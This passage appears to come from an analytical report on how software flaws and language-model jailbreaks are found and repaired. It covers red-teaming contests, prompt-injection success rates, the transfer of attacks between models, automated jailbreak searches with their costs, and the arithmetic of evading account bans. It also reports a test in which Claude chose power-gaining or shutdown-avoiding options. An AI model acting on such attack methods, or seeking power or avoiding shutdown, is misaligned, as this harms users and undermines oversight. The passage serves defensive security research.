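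Browsers come closest to immediate patching. Google needs one or two days to triage, fix, test and release an urgent Chrome patch, and the browser downloads it automatically. But the patch takes effect only when the user restarts Chrome, and many people put that off. Google is working on ways to replace parts of the browser while it runs, and is testing a schedule of two security updates a week. Company computers can be slower. Under Microsoft's automatic patching service, which Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast, an update takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's devices, and the service forces a restart only on day 11.

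A well-staffed vendor can also make some patches unnecessary. Mozilla changed Firefox's design to block a whole type of sandbox escape that researchers kept reporting. The logs of its AI search record many attempts at that type of escape, and the change blocked them all. Google is adding similar protections to Chrome and using Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, to rewrite the parts that have had the most flaws. Such changes don't give attackers a useful list of individual flaws, and they keep working when a better model is released.

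Small open-source projects may have no one available to write patches. Their flaws also affect large products. Chrome and its related projects use more than 2,300 outside components, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. Google now plans to update all of them automatically. It has also joined other companies in giving $12.5 million to help maintainers handle vulnerability reports, and helped found a clearinghouse that screens the reports. This is a sensible use of money if repair is the bottleneck, because paying for more searching would only add to the flaws waiting to be fixed.

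Medical devices, industrial controllers and cheap internet-connected appliances are in the worst position. Some can be updated only during rare maintenance periods, and others depend on a manufacturer that may not issue updates. Mandiant, now part of Google, expects that AI will eventually make new code harder to exploit than ever, but warns that attackers will use it to attack existing systems before defenders have strengthened them. If one of these devices contains the same library as a browser, every fix to that library that the browser's developers publish may reveal a flaw that the device will keep for years. The browser's patch does not protect the device, though its owner can isolate it from the internet or replace it.

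## Which assumptions hold for language models

Unlike an appliance that nobody can patch, a language model that runs on its developer's servers can be updated for every user at once. Knowing what to change is harder. A jailbreak is ordinary text that works because of what the model learned in training, so there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. The models of attack and defense in the earlier sections rely on six assumptions about flaws, most of which fit jailbreaks poorly.

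| Assumption | Flaws in ordinary software | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws can be counted | Yes, given a rule for what counts as one | Unknown for distinct weaknesses |
| Flaws are independent | Only roughly | Fails |
| A found flaw can be removed | Usually | Partly, often at a cost to harmless requests |
| Repairs last | Usually | Holds if the developer keeps training and testing on old attacks |
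| Search is random | True of simple fuzzers, not of people | Fails |
| Both sides face the same difficulty | Depends on who has the source code | Fails for closed models, and misleads for open ones |

### How many prompts there are

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^100, or 10^500, different prompts of 100 tokens. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but if one in 10^400 were a jailbreak, there would be 10^100 jailbreaks.

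Every real language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Calling the attack surface unbounded, as people often do, is exact only if prompts can have any length. The limit doesn't help testers much because, as Vassilev (2025) points out in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, nobody has the resources to try every string that fits.

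Vassilev also proves that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts if length is unlimited. If there were finitely many, one would be the longest. But adding a request about the weather to the front of it, and telling the model to ignore that request, would produce a longer forbidden prompt. The number of prompts is a poor measure of danger, because the padded prompt exploits the same weakness as the original and one repair may stop both.

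Language models may have far fewer distinct weaknesses than there are possible jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard for model security, describes jailbreaks as combinations of reusable techniques that it calls primitives. With 30 primitives, an attacker could form about a billion combinations and apply each to any harmful request. A defender who made a model resist all 30 might not have to consider each combination, unless combining techniques creates new weaknesses. But the proposed list is not exhaustive, and nobody knows how long a complete one would be.

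### Whether flaws can be counted

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of filters against jailbreaks in which researchers received 113 reports through HackerOne. Developers can count such reports more easily than the flaws behind them, because there is no agreed unit for a flaw. Two reports may describe the same trick in different words, and one report may combine several.

The count of flaws is even less certain because a model's answers vary by chance and some jailbreaks work only occasionally. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sampled ten answers to each prompt and recorded both the average harm and the worst case. A prompt that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten tries. Whether a tester lists it as a flaw depends on how many times they try it and what threshold they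 set.

People can agree that a reported jailbreak is real and still disagree about how serious a flaw it is. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to two of the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 12, 2026, because of a reported jailbreak. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes Anthropic's view that this was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that works for some kinds of requests and not others.

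Researchers can try to estimate the number of undiscovered weaknesses from the overlap between two searches, a method called capture-recapture. If one team finds 60 weaknesses and another finds 40, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) summarizes the method's known problems: it fails when the searches depend on each other, it gives too low a total when some items are easier to find than others, and it needs an assumption that the data can't test. Two teams that have read the same papers on jailbreaks will probably try the same techniques first. If that raised the overlap from 20 to 30, the estimate would drop to 80, although the true number had not changed.

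### Whether flaws are independent

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models on 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. The more strongly a jailbreak affected one model, the more likely it was to work on another, especially if the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. This suggests that jailbreaks exploit something basic in how models represent text, not only gaps in their safety training.

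*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) collected a set of 50 confirmed failures from each of eight open models, 400 in total. The failures came from 309 different prompts, and 68 of those prompts (22%) appeared in the sets for two or more models. That figure probably understates how much the models' weaknesses overlap, because a prompt could work on a model without being among its 50 clearest failures.

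If flaws are related, overlooking one technique may leave a defender open to thousands of prompts that they could have stopped by understanding it. An attacker can also take a technique that works on one model and try it on the next. This resembles the early years of stack overflows, when the side that reacted first to a new type of flaw gained the most.

### Whether a found flaw can be removed

Canesse and colleagues tested repairs that use steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs so that it refuses more readily. For each failure, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. They also generated ten harmless requests that resembled the original, five in structure and five in their alarming words. A good repair would make the model refuse the original and all its variants and still answer the harmless requests. These are four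 of the results, with the names of the steering methods in parentheses:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B (AlphaSteer) | 40% to 93% | 99% to 94% |
| Mistral 7B (AdaSteer) | 32% to 77% | 99% to 96% |
| Llama 8B (AdaSteer) | 31% to 89% | 97% to 65% |
| Gemma 4B (AST) | 18% to 87% | 99% to 28% |

Developers could easily overlook this damage. After one repair, the share of harmless requests that the Llama model answered fell by 26 percentage points, but its score on a standard test of general knowledge fell by less than 0.1 points. These models are small and steering is only one kind of repair, so retraining or a separate filter might do better.

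Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). It also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes.

A successful software patch normally closes a flaw completely, while a filter of this kind only makes the attack less likely to work. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The real risk may be lower, since similar attempts probably fail together and Anthropic can watch for repeated ones.

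### Whether repairs last

A corrected line of code stays corrected until a programmer changes it. But all of a language model's behavior depends on the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so training it for one purpose can undo what it learned for another. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* cites evidence that later training can disrupt safeguards in this way.

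Developers can prevent much of this by training on old attacks along with new ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats got past the filter. An automated system fixed 14 of these failures, and the six fixes that the paper describes in detail took 16 to 24 hours each. Staff took over the remaining case, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system had failed twice.

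For each repair, the system retrains the filter from its starting point on examples of every threat so far. Ming and colleagues score the filter by F1, which is 100 for a perfect filter and falls when it misses threats or blocks harmless requests. On a jailbreak that rewrites requests in classical Chinese, the filter scored 73 before the repair, 96.7 after it and 96.2 after five more rounds. By the end, its score had fallen by no more than 0.6 points on any of the five earlier threats in the detailed record. But the rules allow each new version to score up to five points lower on an old threat than the previous version did. Such losses could add up over dozens of rounds, and six rounds are too few to rule that out.

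The repairs also worked on attacks the filter had not trained on. For three jailbreak techniques, the team reproduced attacks from published research and kept them out of the training data. Scores on these attacks rose from 75 to 94, from 89 to 98 and from 77 to 92 in the rounds that dealt with each technique. The filter seems to have learned something about the techniques themselves, not just the prompts it trained on.

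*DARWIN* (2026) gives similar evidence from a laboratory contest in which a filter and an automated attacker improved together. Later filters resisted earlier attackers better, and the success rate of attack families absent from the filter's training fell from 54% to 26%. New attacks still got through. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 models and found that they generally worked less well on newer models. This result is consistent with lasting repairs, although developers have had the most opportunity to train against published methods.

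### Whether search is random

Reliability growth models assume that testers choose inputs at random. Prompts chosen that way would be almost all gibberish. Attackers instead start with techniques that have worked before and adjust them based on the model's responses.

Defenders can also use feedback. In *DARWIN*, the filter detected an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine tests when the automated attacker adapted to the filter's current weaknesses. It detected 91.7% without that feedback and 89.6% when trained on a fixed set of attacks.

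Since neither side searches at random, the K/t law and the Good-Turing estimate can't predict when the next jailbreak will appear. A month without new findings may mean only that all the testers are using the same methods, and someone with a new idea could find a jailbreak on the first day.

### Why no fixed set of guardrails is complete

Vassilev's main result is that no fixed set of guardrails (training, filters and other controls) can block every forbidden prompt. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth, using statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so if there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

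Suppose a checker could prove, for some prompt, that no program shorter than n bits can print it. A program could then search all possible proofs, stop at the first that worked, and print its prompt. This program needs little more than the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. If n is large, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that supposedly no program that short can print. The checker therefore can't prove such a statement for large n, even when it is true.

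The argument is valid for proofs, but it doesn't follow that some harmful prompt will get past every filter. The unprovable truth is about how complex a prompt is, and a filter can block a prompt without measuring its complexity. A filter that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak but would be useless, so the problem is to stop harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Vassilev gives a better reason to expect failures, which is that requests can be ambiguous. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history or academic cryptography, or a request for instructions, and the wording alone doesn't show which. Nobody has a proof of safety either. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that such proofs start from a security assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. It is unclear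 what the assumption would be for an AI agent.

Vassilev's theorem covers guardrails that never change. Vassilev accepts that updates make an attacker's task harder, because prompts that get past the old guardrails may fail against the new ones. If the developer can keep updating them, an attacker has to find and use a jailbreak before the developer fixes it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, which can't guarantee safety but can make a system as difficult to break as possible.

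### How far repeated repair can go

Majumdar and Chavan, whose deterrence condition appeared among the race models, also worked out when repeated repair is enough. They assume a fixed list of N attacks. In each round, every attack that still works has a probability of at least ε of being reported by testers, and the developer repairs all reported attacks before the next round. They also assume that no later update undoes a repair.

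A particular attack then survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives can't be more than the sum of their separate chances. If T is the number of rounds until none is left,

P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t.

The right-hand side shrinks toward zero as t grows, so the repairs finish with probability 1. Majumdar and Chavan verified this proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. With 1,000 attacks and ε at 1%, about 990 rounds give at least a 95% chance that everything has been repaired.

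The difficulty is that ε may be extremely small. If one adds up the chances of discovery for all the open attacks, the total is the average number of open attacks that testers report in that round. Each chance is at least ε, so

ε ≤ (average number of reports per round) / (number of open attacks).

If testers report 1,000 attacks a round and 10^100 are open, ε can't be more than 10^−97, and repairing each one individually would take at least 10^97 rounds. The theorem is still true, but it offers no practical protection.

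Repairs therefore have to cover whole families of attacks. Majumdar and Chavan consider N attacks divided equally into m families. One attack, chosen at random, appears in each round. If each repair covers only that attack, covering all N attacks takes N × H_N rounds on average, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. If each repair covers the attack's whole family, it takes m × H_m rounds on average. For a million attacks in 100 families, that is 14.4 million rounds with single-attack repairs and 519 with family-wide repairs. The second average depends only on the number of families, so 100 families of 10^98 attacks each would also take 519 rounds.

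The result depends on how complete the repairs are. If half of them block the whole family and the rest fail, the average wait only doubles. But if every repair blocks the same nine tenths of a family, as some of the steering repairs roughly did with harmful variants, 10^97 attacks in a family of 10^98 will still work. Families that testers rarely encounter also cause long delays. One with a 1-in-10,000 chance of turning up in each round takes 10,000 rounds on average to appear, however many attacks it contains.

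The list of possible attacks can also grow, for example when a model gets a longer context window or a new tool. If the list is endless and the developer repairs one attack per round, in order, every attack is eventually covered, but some attack is always open. Majumdar and Chavan prove that each attack on a growing list is eventually covered with probability 1, provided its chance of discovery never falls below some fixed positive level once it becomes possible. This does not guarantee that every attack is covered at any given time, and an attacker needs only one that still works.

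Testers will still eventually find an attack if their chance of finding it declines over time, as long as it doesn't decline too quickly. If they find an attack in round t with probability 1/t, starting in round 2, the chance that it is still open after round n is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the attack has a 50% chance of staying open forever. A developer that reduces its testing for old types of attack too quickly may therefore never find some of them. When a developer discovers an attack through a real incident, the repair can only prevent later incidents.

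### Who has the weights

In the earlier source-code example, the attacker needed 10,000 hours to find the next flaw if both sides had the code and 50,000 if only the defenders had it. A language model's weights are the closest thing it has to source code. Attackers can use a closed model only through a service, so they see its answers but not the weights and filters, which its developer can study. This resembles the 50,000-hour case. Anyone can download an open-weight model, which resembles the 10,000-hour case.

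Someone attacking a closed model can practice on an open-weight one, and Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better between more similar models. This practice lowers the attacker's difficulty factor, λ. If λ fell from 5 to 2, the search would take 20,000 hours instead of 50,000. The estimate that λ is 3 to 5 comes from ordinary software, and no one seems to have measured it for language models.

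For an open-weight model, the 10,000 hours may be irrelevant, because someone who has the weights may not need to find a flaw. They can train the model further until its safeguards stop working. The developer also can't repair or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak discovered next year will still work on them. A company that uses an open-weight model in its product can add filters, but those filters protect only that product.

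Published research may exaggerate the attackers' advantage. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, while peer reviewers expect a defense to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Companies also publish little about the defenses they use. The counts measure what researchers publish, so they can't show how often real attackers succeed.

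### What the operator of a closed model can do

The suspension of Fable 5 shows how much control a developer has over a closed model. The government's order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off access to both models for all users, then restored it on July 1. A vendor of ordinary software can't cut off access to copies on its customers' computers. Users also never receive a copy of the new filter, so attackers can only test it by sending prompts. They can't compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, as they can with a Firefox patch.

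Frequent updates limit how long a jailbreak is useful. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours. Someone who found a universal jailbreak, one that works for nearly any request, might get only a few harmful answers before it stopped working. This assumes the developer notices the jailbreak quickly. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours are counted only from when its staff take up a threat, and the staff need at least 30 examples before the automated repair can start. An attacker like Paddy, who wanted one short list, might need only one answer.

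Monitoring makes the search risky. Unlike Paddy, who had his own copy of Windows, someone attacking a closed model sends every attempt to the operator. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then has a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban and needs about 11 accounts on average.

Bans are less effective when new accounts are easier to get, which was also the problem with curl's bans. Anthropic suspended its models for everyone because it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, which suggests that operators know little about many of their users. Attackers who first practice on an open-weight model also make fewer attempts where anyone can see them.

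An operator can put one filter on the prompt and another on the answer. If each misses 5% of attacks, 0.25% get past both when their failures are independent, and 5% when they miss the same attacks. Unlike a browser's layers, these filters are hard to attack one at a time, as long as the service gives the same refusal whichever filter stopped the attempt.

The second filter can also help improve the first. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), when a jailbreak gets past the prompt filter but the answer filter catches it, the system stores the prompt as a candidate for the next update. This feedback loop doesn't record attacks that get past both filters, which do the most harm.

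## Measured attack success against language models

Testing can easily miss an attack that rarely works, but the attack may still succeed after release because users send a model far more prompts than its developers can try. If a model gives a forbidden answer to one query in a million, the chance that 100,000 tests all miss it is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 90%. Over ten million queries, the model would give ten forbidden answers on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. Even if all 100,000 tests pass, the true rate could be as high as three in 100,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would produce 300 forbidden answers over ten million queries.

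### Forecasting the worst prompt

A prompt that a model refuses 999 times may get an answer the next time, so testers who record only whether each prompt worked lose useful information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measured how close each failed prompt came to working. They define a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces the harmful output. For a specific output, they could calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word, without waiting for the output to appear.

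They then studied how the highest p in a set of prompts rises as the set grows. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplied −ln p for the worst prompt by roughly the same factor. Suppose −ln p is 10 for the worst of 100 prompts and 8 for the worst of 1,000, so that the factor is 0.8. The forecast continues the pattern:

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance that the worst prompt works on one try |
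|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.4 | 1 in 600 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.1 | 1 in 170 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect such a pattern. Many distributions share the same few tail shapes. For one of these shapes, −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest values in the small test and extended it. This method predicts how bad the worst prompt will be, whereas the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next test reveals something new.

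Their main test used prompts that asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

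They also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts succeeds if each is tried once. That chance can be high even when no single prompt works reliably, because small chances add up. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

A specific sentence is only a stand-in for what an attacker wants, since a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time. The method reduces the number of prompts needed more than the amount of computing, because it requires at least 100 answers per prompt. A test with 1,000 prompts would need 100,000 answers.

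The forecasting method also worked fairly well without an attacker. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions and measured how often it chose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice under any instruction were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the small test had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when developers most need a forecast.

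The method assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption, as does a new group of users with different requests. The forecast can also fail because the line is fitted to only ten values, or because the small test never reached the tail of the distribution. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while forecasting for a model that answers billions of queries a day would require several more.

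### Two contests against AI agents

Public contests test models against people who adapt their prompts and compete for money. Gray Swan, a security company, ran two large contests against AI agents. Much of the effort went into prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first contest, held in March and April 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sponsored with several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

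| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The first contest had about four times as many participants as the second, but nearly seven times as many attempts and about seven times as many successes. Successes therefore tracked attempts more closely than participants. The second contest used different scenarios and usually also required the agent's final answer to conceal the attack, so the similar success rates don't show that models had failed to improve.

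In the first contest, participants got every model to violate every kind of rule they were asked to break. The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of the 44 scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the share approached 100% for most models. Independent tries would produce about the same result, since ten tries that each have a 20% chance of success will succeed at least once 89% of the time. These attacks had already worked against at least one model, so a beginner would need far more tries.

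Persistence within a conversation can matter as much as repeated attempts. Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks over longer conversations on 15 models. Success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single messages and from 8% to 88% for conversations. The rate rose from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4. For three Amazon models the rate fell, so a test of either kind alone can rank models wrongly.

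### Whether findings declined

In the HackerOne programs that Maillart and colleagues studied, discoveries declined as 1/t^0.4 after launch. Dziemian and colleagues saw no such decline. Successes against each model, even the hardest to break, grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the contest ended.

This is weaker evidence of an endless supply of flaws than it appears. The supply shrinks only if someone repairs the flaws people find, and the contest was designed to collect successful attacks, not to test repairs. The organizers removed exact duplicates but counted slightly altered copies as new successes. In one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, the same template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organizers also added new scenarios during the contest, and participants could reuse attacks that had worked before. A bug bounty program might also see no decline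 if it paid for every reworded report of the same flaw.

Average success rates also hide large differences between targets. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and participants failed to break it in 24 of the 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly over the scenarios and each attempt had the same chance of success, only about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken. An attacker who needs one particular action from this model may therefore have a much harder task than the 0.5% rate suggests, while one who will settle for any action has an easier one. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of 8.5%, in all 37 scenarios.

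The contest gave attackers more information than they would usually have, including the whole conversation and the exact action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also note that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

The prompt injection contest ran again in several months of 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October with $300,000 in prizes. More money may attract more specialists, as it did at Google, so a rise in successful attacks would not by itself mean that the models had become more vulnerable.

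### Which attacks transfer between models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first broken:

| Model the attacks first broke | Success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every one |
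| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Attacks that worked on the strongest model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same asymmetry, and that models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. The figures may overstate natural transfer, because participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for others before submitting it. Only 44 of the rerun attacks came from Claude Opus 4.5.

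The asymmetry matters for attackers who practice on a model they can download, such as Qwen3 VL. None of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so practicing on a weak open-weight model may do little to lower the difficulty factor, λ, for a strong closed one. Practice could still teach an attacker something that replaying old attacks doesn't measure. A company defending a weaker model would learn more from attacks that broke the strongest model than from attacks that broke other low-ranked models.

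### Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks

Most successful attacks in the agent contests targeted one scenario at a time. Anthropic required more when it offered rewards through HackerOne for universal jailbreaks of its constitutional classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. An attacker had to get detailed answers to a set of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and the filters defended against universal jailbreaks throughout. Anthropic estimated the hours from usage logs and checked the estimate by surveying active participants.

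Nearly 5,000 hours of searching is not conclusive, because the same arithmetic applies to hours as to queries. Even if a search of that length had no success, the average time to a success could be as short as 1,600 hours. This assumes that all hours are equally productive, but an expert may make more progress on the first day than a beginner does in a month. For a later version of the filters, Anthropic also asked the UK and US government institutes and the research organization FAR.AI to look for weaknesses.

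### Hours of expert work

UK AISI has a team of specialists who attack models before and after release. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that they have found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. What has changed is the time they need:

| System | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system from 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
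| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Hacking | Hours, in some cases |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, which adds that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version. Penligent, a security vendor, cites OpenAI's account that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch.

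Each figure is the time to a single success, so it depends heavily on luck. If two systems are equally hard to break and successes arrive at random, one will take at least five times as long as the other in a third of comparisons. The second will take at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours therefore probably reflects a real increase in difficulty, though UK AISI may have picked that pair because the contrast was so large. The difference between seven hours and six is not meaningful, particularly as the requests were of different kinds.

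Defenses also vary widely within the same period. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, the head of the UK AISI team, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and in data from the 2025 agent contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work a company puts into its safeguards.

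### Whether rising cost is depletion

Suppose a system has many equally rare weaknesses and the time to find one rises fortyfold. The developer could have found and repaired 97.5% of the weaknesses, or added one filter that independently blocks 97.5% of attacks. An attacker who measures only time can't tell which the developer did, but only the repairs count as depletion.

The evidence points mostly to added barriers. UK AISI found that the same model could take much longer to break for biological requests than for others. If repairs had eliminated the model's general weaknesses, it should have become harder to break for every kind of request. A filter that screens only for biological misuse would produce this gap. The institute credits the progress to added barriers, better training and faster repair of reported jailbreaks.

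GPT-5.6 offers a more direct test, because OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks reported before release. UK AISI still found more attacks in each round and expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The repairs could have been too narrow to cover whole families of attacks. Under the coverage theorems, repair can finish in a practical time only if it covers whole families. Depletion may still have begun, but it could be detected only if UK AISI published the hours for every round and those hours kept rising while the team and the filters stayed the same.

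A newer model can also be easier to attack than its predecessor. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 on the same collection of attacks. Ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests worked on Grok 4.3 when experts chose the combinations, and none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas tested, the number of universal jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.5 was about the same or higher.

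### When attackers automate

Automation lets attackers spend money instead of time. In July 2026, FAR.AI used software to try 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four models, followed by 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 guided by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
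|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expert guidance multiplied the success rate by 12 for Grok 4.5 and by 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The guided attacks mostly exploited areas where random search had already done well, so a cheap automated test can at least show developers where their safeguards are weakest.

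*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,000 for the two models that withstood its attacks. That figure is a statistical lower limit for this kind of search, and it does not rule out a person finding a jailbreak for less. Seven hours of expert work at $250 an hour, for example, would cost $1,750. The test also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which may be why FAR.AI found no jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol while UK AISI kept finding them in GPT-5.6 before its launch.

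The collection allows more than 100 million combinations, and 1,000 tries found none that worked. If those tries were a fair sample, as many as 0.3% of the combinations, or 300,000, could still work.

The most skilled attackers also automate their work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the UK AISI team sent thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused a request, until it complied. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work will become a less useful measure if an expert can build a tool once and run it against many models, much as Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox became cheap after expensive preparation.

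Defenders can use the same approach on a larger scale. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip (about 80 years) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. UK AISI's success in every round suggests that this much computation does not replace a few good specialists, although nobody has published how many jailbreaks the search found and OpenAI removed.

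The best way to divide such a budget is uncertain. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. They picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. In one case the cheap model was the better choice because the budget covered ten times as many of its prompts, even though each additional prompt from the expensive model helped more.

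An automated search against a closed model also uses up accounts. At the 1% risk of a ban per attempt in the earlier example, an attacker would lose about 30 accounts over 3,000 attempts. If the model runs on the attacker's own computer, the same search takes only electricity and time.
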